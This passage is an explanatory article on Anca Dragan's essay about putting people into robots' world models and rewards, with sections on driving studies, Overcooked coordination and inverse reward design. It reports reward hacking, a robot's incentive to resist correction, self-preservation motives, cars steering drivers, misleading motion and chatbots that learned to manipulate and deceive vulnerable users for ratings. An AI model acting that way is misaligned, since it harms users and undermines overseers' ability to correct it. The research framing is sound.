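# Anca Dragan's "Putting the Human into the AI Equation": people in a robot's world model and objective

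## What the essay argues and where it came from

*Putting the Human into the AI Equation* is a short essay by the roboticist Anca Dragan about how researchers define an artificial agent. It appeared in John Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection of 25 essays responding to the mathematician Norbert Wiener and his book on automation and society, *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). Dragan argues that the usual mathematical definition of an agent leaves people out, which did little harm while robots worked on their own but becomes a problem once they work among people. Brockman's web page for the book summarizes her thesis: "People will have to formally enter the AI problem definition somewhere."

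In 2019 Dragan was an assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, where she ran the InterACT Lab. The lab works on algorithms for human-robot interaction. Edge's short biography, *Anca Dragan*, lists assistive robots, manufacturing and autonomous cars as applications of this work. She was also a co-principal investigator of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell founded in 2016. Open Philanthropy's grant record, *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016*, lists her among Russell's founding collaborators, with the roboticist Pieter Abbeel and the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths. The centre aims to turn AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", which CHAI (2022) describes as systems that people can still control when their decisions are as good as human ones or better.

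Dragan now directs AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind and is an associate professor at Berkeley, according to *Anca Dragan*, her profile at the research organisation FAR.AI. CHAI's *Our People* lists her among the centre's faculty. In October 2026 she was still writing about safety for Google, as co-author with Popa of *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026).

### States, actions and rewards

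Dragan uses "robot" for any artificial agent that chooses actions, with or without a body. She explains that a researcher defines a robot by specifying its states, actions and rewards. In her example of a delivery robot, the states are locations and the actions are moves to nearby locations. The reward function scores each action in each state, giving the robot a high reward for reaching its destination and a small penalty for every move.

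If a robot earns 10 points for arriving and loses 1 point for each move, a four-move route totals 6 points and a seven-move route totals 3. A robot that maximizes its total takes the shorter route, even though nobody told it to hurry. A policy is a rule that gives the robot an action for every state, and much of AI research is about finding ways to turn any set of states, actions and rewards into a good policy.

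Dragan thinks researchers doing that work assume that if they succeed, the resulting robots will be useful to people. She thinks this assumption has held up fairly well so far. A program that sorts cells into cancerous and benign fits the definition, and so does a robot that vacuums the rug while its owner is out. An engineer can specify such a task completely and in isolation, because it doesn't depend on what a person decides in the meantime.

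The tasks that people now want done are harder to separate from the people involved. An autonomous car has to weigh its passenger's time against consideration for other drivers. A personal assistant has to work out how much help its user wants and which jobs the user would rather keep. A diagnostic system has to explain its recommendation well enough for a person to check it, and a tutoring program needs examples that teach a person something. In each case, the right action depends on facts about a person that are not in a list of locations. Dragan gives examples but no data to support her premise that demand for AI is moving toward such tasks.

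### People act, and they respond to the robot

The coordination problem is Dragan's name for the difficulty of making a robot's actions fit with those of people who act for their own reasons. Robot builders often include a person's position in the state and have the robot assume that the person will keep moving in the same direction at about the same speed. Dragan observes that such a robot treats a person no differently from a ball rolling across a flat surface. The assumption is false, but it works well enough for many robots. For example, a household robot can detect someone coming down the hall, move aside, and return to its task once the person has passed.

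Predicting a person's motion as if they were a ball causes problems when the person does something a ball would not. A driver who changes lanes moves sideways for a few seconds and then straightens out. A hand reaching for one object curves around the others and stops. A robot that expects the motion to continue will sometimes get out of the way for no reason, and at other times be in the wrong place when the person turns.

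Dragan argues that a robot needs at least a reasonable forecast of human actions, because one that simply guards against the worst thing a person might do is useless. A car that plans for the worst case, for example, rules out every move as too risky and gets stuck. To forecast what a person will do, the robot has to estimate what they are trying to do. Dragan uses the term "human internal state" for a person's goals, preferences, attention and beliefs about the robot. Sensors can't measure this state directly, but the robot can infer it from behaviour. Someone who starts walking towards the right side of a hallway is probably going into the next room on the right.

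Dragan argues that a robot must also account for its own influence on people, because they watch it and adjust to what it does. A robot that first predicts what everyone intends and then plans around the prediction treats those intentions as fixed, so it becomes extremely defensive and confuses the people around it. She compares the result to human drivers stuck at a four-way stop. When one car edges forward, the best move for the others changes. A robot whose plan leaves out that influence cannot negotiate with people over who goes first through a narrow door or who does what at breakfast.

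People also need to predict what robots will do, so Dragan wants the state to include the person's beliefs about the robot, and wants the robot to account for how its actions change those beliefs. For instance, a robot carrying something heavy might move differently so that people nearby can tell how hard it is for the robot to manoeuvre.

All of this applies even when the robot has the right goal. A car whose objective perfectly captured its passenger's wishes would still have to get across the intersection.

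### People decide what the reward should be

A robot alone in an empty house has no coordination problem, but it still faces what Dragan calls the value-alignment problem, which is how to make it pursue what people want when they cannot state it perfectly. Somebody has to write the robot's reward function, and people are bad at this. Dragan mentions an agent in a racing game that was rewarded according to the game's score and found a loophole that yielded endless points without winning the race. She also takes an example from Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in which a vacuuming robot rewarded for the dust it sucks in dumps the dust out and sucks it in again.

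Both machines optimised well. A weaker program might never have found the loophole, which is why Dragan thinks better optimisation puts more of the burden on the designer. She had told an interviewer from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from technology, that things can go wrong even when people plan to use AI for good, because they specify its objectives and constraints poorly.

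A robot that takes its reward function literally is also harder to correct. If it optimizes only the score its designer wrote down, a person who steps in to change its behaviour lowers that score, so the robot has a reason to resist.

Dragan proposes that robots should optimise for what people want internally and treat what people say and do, including the reward function they write, as evidence about it. Researchers who followed this line call the written function a proxy reward, which may differ from the true reward, the function that captures what the designer or user wants. The robot should allow for the chance that the designer overlooked something, and it should ask. The difficulty remains, because a robot that reads behaviour as evidence needs a theory of how wants lead to behaviour, and any mistake in that theory becomes a mistake about what the person wants.

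Dragan also says that AI research cannot decide how a robot should combine the values of different people when those values conflict. A robot may serve a whole family or an office team, it has one or more designers, and it affects strangers who never chose to deal with it, such as the pedestrians around an autonomous car. Researchers can only build tools that combine these people's values in whatever way people decide on.

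Dragan concludes from the two problems that people must be part of the definition from the start. In her view, builders cannot create highly capable AI in isolation and make it compatible with people afterwards. This is the boldest step in the essay and the one she argues for least. A builder could accept everything she writes about intersections and vacuum cleaners and still plan to add a model of people later. The best reply the essay allows is that a state recording only where people are leaves out what they intend and what they believe about the robot, and adding those things means redoing the planning that depends on the state.

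Two of Dragan's CHAI colleagues discuss related problems in the same book. Russell's essay, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", extends the problem of a badly specified objective to superintelligent machines. According to the extract on Brockman's page, such machines may have an insuperable motive to preserve themselves in order to achieve the objective. Griffiths, in "The Artificial Use of Human Beings", focuses on the human side and argues that a system can infer what people want only if it has a good generative model of their behaviour, meaning a model that can produce the kind of behaviour it explains.

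### The same programme in mathematics

Dragan's essay has no equations and reports no experiments. She had already set out the programme formally in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), a summary of several years' work with Russell, Griffiths, Abbeel and others. That paper models the robot and the human as two players in a game. The state has one part for the world, one for the robot and one for the human. Each player has a reward function that depends on both players' actions and on parameters that the other player may not know. Dragan writes the human's parameters as θ_H (theta).

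The essay discusses coordination and value alignment under separate headings, so the connection between them is easy to miss. The paper's notation shows that both problems arise because the robot doesn't know θ_H. The robot has to estimate θ_H for a driver in the next lane to predict what that driver will do, and for its own user because that is what it should optimise. Dragan argues that a robot built to help someone does not really have access to its own reward function, because the function is part of that person's internal state.

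| Part of the standard definition | What the essay changes | Research that makes it precise |
|---|---|---|
| States: where things are, people included | Add what people want, what they intend and what they believe about the robot | Inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a hidden reward function from behaviour |
| Actions: only the robot's | Include people's actions and their responses to the robot | The two-player game in Dragan's 2017 paper, and driving studies that use it |
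| Reward: a designer writes it and the robot takes it as given | Treat the written reward as evidence | Inverse reward design, which infers the true reward from the proxy and the situations the designer had in mind |
| Policy: collect the most written reward | Pursue what people want, and seek their guidance | Assistance games, in which robot and person share a reward function that only the person knows |

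Most of this research needs a rule that links what people want to what they do. The usual one is the noisily rational model, which Dragan calls "approximately rational". It assumes that a person is more likely to choose an option the more reward it brings them, with some error:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each option by the sum over all options gives the probabilities. The number β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better option. Dragan's paper leaves out β, which is the same as setting it to 1, and applies the rule to whole sequences of actions and their total reward.

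In the hallway example, the bedroom is on the right and the living room is on the left. Suppose that for someone heading to the bedroom, a step to the right has a reward of 2 and a step to the left has a reward of 1. With β = 1, the two weights are e² ≈ 7.39 and e¹ ≈ 2.72, so the person steps right with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or about 0.73. At β = 0, reward makes no difference and the probability is 0.5. At β = 5, the probability is above 0.99.

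The exponential comes from a principle called maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over a person's choices would give the same average reward, and the exponential one requires the fewest further assumptions. That is a reason to use it, but it does not show that people choose this way.

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the model backwards. Ordinary planning starts from a reward function and produces behaviour; inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and infers the reward function that would explain it. In the version that Dragan gives, the robot holds a belief, a probability for each possible value of θ_H, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

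new belief(θ_H) ∝ old belief(θ_H) × P(observed behaviour, given θ_H)

Suppose the robot in the hallway starts at 0.5 for each room, and the step values are reversed for someone who wants the living room. With β = 1, one step to the right raises the probability of "bedroom" to 0.73, a second to 0.88 and a third to 0.95. With β = 5, a single step raises it above 0.99, even if the person only stepped around a toy on the floor. A robot that overestimates how reliable people are will therefore become certain too soon.

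The formula also limits what anyone can learn from choices. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probabilities, and doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β. So from choices alone, a robot cannot tell whether a person cares a lot but chooses carelessly or cares less but chooses carefully.

Inverse reinforcement learning in its original form also assumes a passive observer, who studies recorded demonstrations by someone acting alone. Dragan lists what has to change when the robot interacts with the person. It must draw conclusions while the person is still moving, and it can ask questions or take physical actions to find out more. A person who knows that the robot is learning will behave differently, and may start to teach it. Besides demonstrations, the robot can learn something about what the person wants from a push on its arm, an order, or the reward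 function the designer wrote.

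## Planning around people who react to the robot

In the two-player game from Dragan's 2017 paper, the robot's total reward over a plan of T steps is

R_R(x⁰, u_R, u_H; θ_R) = Σ r_R(xᵗ, u_Rᵗ, u_Hᵗ; θ_R), summed over t = 0 to T

Here x⁰ is the starting state, u_R and u_H are the robot's and the human's sequences of actions, and θ_R stands for the robot's goals and priorities. The human's total, R_H, has the same form, with θ_H in place of θ_R, and neither player can see the other's θ.

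An exact solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only their own. Dragan gives three reasons not to look for one. First, the computation is intractable. Second, when the two rewards differ, the game has many equilibria, and the robot would not know which one the person had in mind. At a narrow door, for instance, "robot first" and "person first" are both equilibria, and the two collide if each picks the one that favours them. Third, people don't work out equilibria in everyday tasks, so even an exact solution would predict their behaviour badly.

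Her group therefore replaced the game with simpler problems, and each one rests on an assumption about how people behave.

### Obstacles, collaborators and drivers who respond

The crudest assumption is that the person is a moving obstacle, like the rolling ball in Dragan's essay. This makes planning easy because the robot doesn't have to consider how the person will react to it.

A more generous assumption is that the person wants exactly what the robot wants and will carry out their half of the best joint plan:

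(u_R*, u_H*) = the pair of action sequences that maximizes R_R(x⁰, u_R, u_H)

The robot then plans as if it could move the person like an extra limb. Real people depart from the plan almost at once, so the robot has to keep replanning from wherever they end up.

Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested how much this replanning helps. They recruited 234 people online and analysed data from 196. Each participant steered an on-screen avatar and worked with a robot partner to visit five or six targets as fast as possible. Some targets needed only one player, and others needed both at once. A fixed robot made one plan and changed it only when it failed. A reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a target. A predictive robot replanned while the person was still moving, using the noisily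 rational model to infer where they were heading.

The reactive robot's teams finished 0.52 seconds faster on average than the fixed robot's, and the predictive robot's teams were another 0.47 seconds faster. When the researchers told the robot the person's goal, its teams finished 0.69 seconds faster than the reactive robot's. The predictive robot therefore achieved about two-thirds of the gain that came from knowing the goal, even though it was wrong about the goal 27% of the time. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the reactive robot 0.72 points above the fixed one, and the predictive robot 0.91 points above the reactive one.

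The participants only clicked on a target, and the software moved their avatar along a preset curve. Liu and colleagues wanted people to control the motion themselves in a later study. They also doubted that a robot that adapts helps everywhere, because people prefer a robot that takes the lead in factories where work is scheduled ahead of time.

People also often don't think as far ahead as a perfect collaborator would. Someone taking a mug from a robot grabs it in the most comfortable way, even if they then have to twist their arm to put it on a shelf. In another study Dragan summarizes, the robot predicted this and chose how to hold the object to influence the person's grip, so that the most comfortable grip was also a good one for the shelf.

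Other drivers are not collaborators at all, because they have their own destinations. For them, Dragan and her colleagues assumed that the person takes the robot's plan as fixed and makes the best of it:

u_H*(u_R) = the human actions that maximize R_H(x⁰, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the robot actions that maximize R_R(x⁰, u_R, u_H*(u_R))

The robot looks for the plan that turns out best for itself once the person has responded. Sadigh, in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes this as a leader–follower game, with the car as leader. To search for a good plan, the car needs to know how much the driver's response shifts when its own plan changes a little. At the driver's best response, the slope of R_H with respect to their own actions is zero. It has to stay zero after the car's plan changes, which gives

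∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ × ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

Suppose a driver dislikes both braking and being crowded, so that R_H = −b² − (m − b)², where b is how hard they brake and m is how far the car cuts in. The second derivative with respect to b is −4 and the mixed derivative is 2, so the formula gives 0.5, meaning the driver brakes half a unit harder for every extra unit the car cuts in.

*Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to driving, using a human reward function learned from demonstrations in a simulator. Dorsa Sadigh's doctoral thesis gives the fullest account. Ten licensed drivers drove alongside a robot car in a simple two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the robot car's reward favoured speed and avoiding collisions. In the experimental condition, the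 researchers added a reward for a particular effect on the human driver, such as slowing them down.

The robot car found its own ways to produce these effects. It merged in front of drivers to slow them down, straddled two lanes to get them to move into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection so that the driver would go first. Sadigh's *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017) reports that drivers were significantly slower in the first scenario (F(1,160) = 228.54), moved to the intended side in the second (F(2,227) = 55.58) and crossed first more often in the third (χ²(1,129) = 106.41), all with p < 0.0001. Real drivers' behavior changed in the predicted direction but did not match the model exactly.

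Dragan's 2017 summary and the thesis describe the baseline differently. In the summary, it is a car that treats the person as an obstacle. In the thesis, the control car differs from the experimental one in that it gets no reward for affecting the driver. On the thesis's description, the experiment shows that a car can influence how people drive when rewarded for doing so, but not that it reaches its own destination sooner by modelling their reactions. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) does report that a car that models people's reactions is more efficient than one that treats them as moving obstacles.

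Efficiency for the car may still be a poor measure of coordination. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) points out that researchers who propose such controllers tend to judge them by measures centred on the automated vehicle and give much less attention to the human driver in the other car.

### Asking with the front wheels

A single learned reward function can't describe every driver. Some never brake for a merging car, and some are looking at their phones. The robot can keep a belief about which type of driver it has met and update it by watching, but drivers cruising in the next lane look much the same whatever their type.

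In the active version of the method, the car does something that different drivers would respond to differently. It nudges towards the next lane or inches into an intersection. To encourage this, Sadigh adds a term for information gain to the robot's reward:

augmented reward = ordinary reward + λ × (H(b) − H(b′))

H measures uncertainty (entropy), b is the robot's belief before the driver responds, and b′ is its belief afterwards. The number λ sets how much the robot will give up to gain information. A belief that the driver is 50% likely to be attentive and 50% likely to be distracted has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 90–10 belief has about 0.47 bits. If the robot starts with the 90–10 belief, an action that reveals for certain whether the driver is attentive gains about 0.47 bits.

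A small example shows why the information is worth giving up some reward. Suppose the car's reward for merging is 10 if the other driver brakes and −100 if they don't, and its reward for waiting is −5. A probe reduces the reward by 1 and reveals whether the driver is distracted. The driver has a 10% chance of being distracted, in which case they will not brake.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected reward |
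|---|---|---|
| Merge at once | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) | −1 |
| Wait | −5 | −5 |
| Probe, then merge only if the driver is attentive | −1 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) | 7.5 |

With these numbers, probing is the best plan whenever the chance of a distracted driver is between about 1% and 93%. It is still the best plan, with a value of 5.6, even if one in five distracted drivers appears attentive when probed.

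The example needs no λ because the car plans how it will use what it learns. A robot that could plan this way on a real road would probe exactly as often as was worthwhile. That computation is also intractable, so the researchers add a bonus for gaining information and choose its weight, λ, by experiment.

Eight people took part in the driving test of this method, either paying attention to the road or playing a game on a phone. Compared with a car that only watched, the probing car assigned a higher probability to "attentive" when the driver was attentive and a lower one when the driver was distracted. In simulation, the car that only watched sometimes got the driver's type backwards.

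Sadigh also reports that the robot's ordinary reward for safety and progress was not enough to prevent dangerous probing, and that in some cases the car came dangerously close to the human's vehicle or even hit it. The table's penalty of 1 for probing is an assumption of the example. On a road, part of the harm falls on the person in the other car, who never agreed to a test.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, note that it is demanding to run in real time even with one person, because the robot has to solve the human's planning problem as part of its own. They trained a neural network to predict how people with different personalities move through a crowd, which let a robot probe tens of people at once. In simulation, probing cut the error in the robot's personality estimates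 by 29.2% compared with only watching. They also toned down the robot's movements to keep people comfortable.

### Motion that reveals intent

A robot can make its goal easier for people to infer by choosing the motion after which an observer would be most confident of it:

u_R* = the robot actions that maximize b′_H(θ_R*)

where b′_H is the observer's belief after seeing the motion and θ_R* is the robot's actual goal.

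A robot arm might reach for the right-hand one of two bottles while a person watches. An observer who thinks both bottles are equally likely might expect the reach to start straight 50% of the time if the goal is the right bottle and 40% of the time if it is the left. Seeing a straight start would then make the observer only 56% sure that the goal is the right bottle. The observer might expect the arm to swing out to the right less often, say 20% of the time for the right bottle and 2% for the left, so seeing that swing would make the observer 91% sure. The swing is less efficient than a straight reach, but it shows the robot's goal earlier. When Dragan and the roboticist Siddhartha Srinivasa tested exaggerated motion of this kind, participants inferred the robot's goal faster.

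A robot can make its goal clear without making the steps it will take easy to predict. Dragan's group also had robots choose a first move that left only one sensible way to finish, even when another plan was slightly more efficient. People found it easier to coordinate with those robots.

The formula does not require θ_R* to be the robot's true goal. If the robot substituted a false goal, it would choose the motion that best misled the observer.

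### Do robots need data about people?

All of these methods start from a model of a person. An alternative is to train robots with one another, without such a model, in the hope that they learn to work with anybody. The standard test is a version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and score points together by making and serving soup.

Micah Carroll, Dragan and their colleagues introduced the test in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Agents trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies, but when paired with a simulated human, they did much worse than agents trained to play with one. The same pattern appeared with real people, though less strongly. An agent trained only with copies of itself learns habits of its own, such as which way to walk around the kitchen, and relies on its partner having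 them too.

Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, accepted the diagnosis but disputed the need for human data. They trained a population of agents, kept copies from earlier in training when the agents were still clumsy, and trained a new agent to play well with all of them. When playing with people, the new agent scored significantly higher than agents trained by self-play and higher than agents trained on a model of human play, and participants strongly preferred it.

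Strouse's method worked poorly when the partner wanted something other than the game's reward. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), the kitchen allows onion soup and tomato soup, which earn the same points, but tomato soup takes more work. Every agent in Strouse's kind of population therefore learns to make onion soup. If a person dislikes onions and starts collecting tomatoes, an agent trained with that population ruins the soup. Its training covered many ways of pursuing the game's reward but no partners with a different reward. The coordination problem here is also a value-alignment problem, because the game's score left out part of what the person wanted.

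More recent work varies the kitchen instead of the partner. For *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ different layouts, so an agent can't rely on habits that suit one kitchen. With human partners, their agent had higher cooperation scores than agents trained with a population of partners. Its advantage over the best existing methods was in participants' ratings. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines the two approaches. It also includes a way to check whether an agent has learned a model of its partner that nobody built in. The researchers have the agent predict the next state of the game and read the partner's predicted position from it.

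*Overcooked* may be too easy a game for testing coordination with unfamiliar partners. *OvercookedV2* (2025) argues that the original is inadequate for this, and adds chance events, changing recipes and cooks who can see only part of the kitchen.

The experiments support half of Dragan's case. Agents that practise only with themselves do coordinate badly with people, but variety in training can fix this without human data. The tomato soup problem is harder to fix this way, because someone has to think of the preference before a training population can include it.

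### Steering people

A robot that plans around people's reactions can also steer their behavior, and this is the main objection to the approach. The drivers in Sadigh's simulator slowed down because someone had given the other car a reward for slowing them down. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), a simulated car blocks another vehicle to find out how fast its simulated driver wants to go, then uses what it learns to raise that vehicle's speed by about 20%.

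Any car that merges affects the car behind it, so some influence is unavoidable. But in the best-response formulas, the robot uses the other driver's reward only to predict them, so it will make them brake hard if that gets it home a second sooner. One remedy is to have the robot plan for the other driver's interests as well as its own. *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging* (2018) takes two cars that must swap lanes before the road ends and has the automated car consider the human driver's goal when it plans. Other researchers have added a courtesy term to the robot's reward, and cars with this term leave more space when they merge in front of someone.

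That remedy works only while the person's reward doesn't change. A driver who brakes for a robot car still wants to get home. But a system that talks to someone every day, or picks what they read, can change what they want, and then "serve the person's reward" no longer has a single meaning.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell, model the person's reward function as part of the state, which the AI's actions can change. Suppose a reader gets 5 points a day from long articles and 3 from angry video clips. A recommender could spend one day, worth 0 points, changing the reader's taste so that clips are worth 8. Over ten days, showing articles earns 50 points. Changing the taste first and then showing clips earns 72 if each day is scored by the reader's taste that day, so a recommender that maximizes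 this total will change the reader's taste. The same ten days earn only 27 by the reader's original taste.

Always letting the original taste decide would rule out changes people are glad of, such as coming to enjoy difficult music. The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment when preferences can change. All of them either risk influence that people would not want or make the AI too cautious to be much use. Shortening the AI's planning horizon partly helps. A recommender that looked only one day ahead would choose 5 points over nothing and not try to change the reader's taste, but it would still use any influence that gained it points the same day.

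Developers already train language models on signals that reward this kind of influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues, again including Dragan, used reinforcement learning to train chatbots on approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all users would hide most of the problem. The researchers decided how gullible the simulated users were, so the experiment doesn't measure how common vulnerable people are among real users.

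The researchers tried mixing safety training into the process and using another language model to filter out bad responses before the chatbot learned from them. Both remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, and some models became manipulative in subtler ways.

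## Inverse reward design: the written reward as evidence

Chatbots that learn from users' approval can end up manipulating people because approval is only a proxy for being helpful. A reward function that a designer writes by hand is a proxy too, and a robot that takes it literally can't notice when it stops matching what the designer wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Abbeel, Russell and Dragan worked out how a robot could instead treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted.

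The running example is an engineer called Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where it can. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function for those. Then the robot meets lava. Alice's function has no sensible value for lava, so the robot may drive through it. Harm caused by this kind of omission is called a negative side effect. The method also targets reward hacking, where a robot scores highly without doing what the designer wanted, like the dust-dumping vacuum cleaner in Russell and Norvig's textbook.

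### From the proxy to a belief about the true reward

The robot takes a set of reward functions that might be the true one and estimates the probability of each, given the proxy reward and a model of the training environment Alice had in mind. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads the robot to behave better in that environment, as judged by the true reward. Behaviour in other environments doesn't affect this likelihood, because the designer never considered it.

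Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. The robot likewise considers what Alice would have written if she had wanted something else.

Each route ξ (xi) through the environment has a list of features φ(ξ) (phi), such as its number of steps and of grass cells. A reward function is a list of weights w, and the reward for a route is w · φ(ξ), which means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. The probability that the designer writes a particular proxy is then

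P(w_proxy | w_true, M) ∝ exp(β × w_true · φ_proxy)

M is the training environment without any rewards, and φ_proxy is the feature list averaged over the routes the robot takes in M when it follows the proxy. The number β sets how good the robot assumes the designer is at choosing proxies. This is the noisily rational model again, except that the person chooses a reward function instead of a step down a hallway.

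Bayes' rule turns this around:

P(w | w_proxy, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w · φ_proxy) / Z(w)

P(w) is the prior probability that w is the true reward. Z(w), the normalizing constant, is the sum of exp(β × w · φ) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ is the feature list the robot would collect under that proxy.

Suppose a training map has a 3-step route over grass and a 5-step route over dirt. Alice can write a proxy that sends the robot over the grass or one that sends it over the dirt, and she writes the dirt proxy. Each step has a reward of −1. If she minds the robot crossing the grass, that subtracts another 6, so the grass route is worth −9 and the dirt route −5. If she doesn't mind, they are worth −3 and −5. With β = 1, she would write the dirt proxy with probability 0.98 in the first case and 0.12 in the second. A robot that started at 50–50 between the two cases would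 now assign a probability of 0.89 to the first.

The robot learns nothing about lava from the same map. Neither route touches any, so "lava is harmless" and "lava has a penalty of 10" fit Alice's proxy equally well and keep their prior odds. This is true even if the proxy gives lava a penalty of zero.

In this example, Z(w) has only two terms. A real designer can choose from infinitely many proxies, and computing each term means solving a planning problem to find what the robot would do under that proxy. The robot can't leave Z(w) out, because Z(w) changes with w. Without it, a reward function that gave every route a high reward would seem to explain any proxy the designer wrote.

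Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies, solves the planning problem for each, and adds up only those terms, plus a term for the candidate w itself. The other replaces the sum over proxies with an integral over routes:

Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave in training if it optimized the proxy reward, then treats that behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times. β is higher when the robot trusts the designer more.

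### Planning for the worst case

A robot may enter lava even when it knows that lava might carry a penalty. Suppose that on a new map, a 4-step route crosses a lava cell and an 8-step route avoids it. Each step has a reward of −1, and the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that lava carries an extra penalty of 10. The expected reward is −4 − 0.2 × 10 = −6 for crossing and −8 for going around, so a robot that maximizes expected reward crosses. It would go around only if it thought the chance of the penalty was above 40%. Averaging over the possible rewards gives the same plan as being certain that the penalty is 2, so the robot's uncertainty has no effect on what it does.

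Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample reward functions from its belief and choose the route with the best worst-case reward across the sample. Crossing could be worth as little as −14, so the robot went around.

This caution makes the robot lose out when the surprise is a good one. Suppose the robot can reach its target in 4 steps, or in 6 steps through an unfamiliar cell that is equally likely to hold gold worth 20 or nothing.

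| Choice | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the lava, 4 steps | −6 | −14 |
| Go around the lava, 8 steps | −8 | −8 |
| Go straight to the target, 4 steps | −4 | −4 |
| Visit the unfamiliar cell, 6 steps | 4 | −6 |

The worst-case planner ignores the unfamiliar cell. It would do so no matter how much the gold was worth, as long as one reward function in its sample made the cell worthless.

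Worst-case planning also depends on what the robot scores as zero. If it measures every route against the one that crosses the lava, crossing scores 0 under both reward functions, while going around scores −4 if lava is harmless and +6 if it is harmful. Both reward functions still rank the two routes as before, but the worst case for going around is now −4, so the cautious robot crosses the lava.

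Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. Using the starting state makes a very uncertain robot stay where it is. Using the average features from training makes it fall back on behaviour like that in training, and this worked best in their tests. The third was based on all the routes available on the map. They suspected the training average did well because the test maps resembled the training maps, and that the right choice would vary from case to case.

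A robot can also be less cautious than this. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example of an agent that can either cut through a tile whose reward it doesn't know or go around it. When the agent plans with the average reward, it values cutting through at 8.0 and going around at 5.2, so it cuts through. When it subtracts two standard deviations for uncertainty, the value of cutting through drops to 2.7 and it goes around. Such an agent could still choose gold if gold's average reward were high enough, but somebody has to decide how many standard deviations to subtract.

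### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps they called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured how often a robot entered lava, comparing robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning with robots that took the proxy literally.

In the side-effects test, the robot could recognize lava but had not encountered it in training. A cautious robot could infer that any weight on lava would have produced the same training behaviour, so it did not rely on the proxy's weight for lava. In the reward-hacking test, the robot had two sensors whose readings agreed on every cell in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A literal robot whose proxy relied on the second sensor could head for the lava, while the cautious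 robot went to the target that both sensors recognized. In both tests, cautious robots entered lava less often than literal ones.

A designer who forgot about lava would be unlikely to have built a lava detector, so the researchers also ran a harder version without one. The robot saw each cell as 50 noisy numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer's rewards were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 example observations, the results were similar to those of the easier tests.

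Both kinds of robot did worse when the researchers trained a classifier to recognize the three known terrains and attached the rewards to its output. The classifier had to label every lava cell as grass, dirt or target, and it had a fair chance of labelling at least one as the target. The cautious robot also faced a harder inference, because it had to find a linear reward that explained behaviour based on the classifier's labels. Many real robots depend on classifiers, so this result matters more outside a grid world.

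Lavaland also favoured cautious robots, because lava was the only new terrain and a robot lost little by avoiding everything unfamiliar. The researchers supplied the proxies, choosing them at random in the easier tests, so the experiments don't show whether the model of designer error fits real designers. That model treats errors as independent, but a person may overlook the same kind of thing every time.

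The method also assumes that rewards are linear, and the robot can find the true reward only if it considers something close to it. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, for example, probably no linear function of those values would represent the true reward well. The method is slow in complex environments because it must solve planning problems during inference.

### Asking the designer, and one reward at a time

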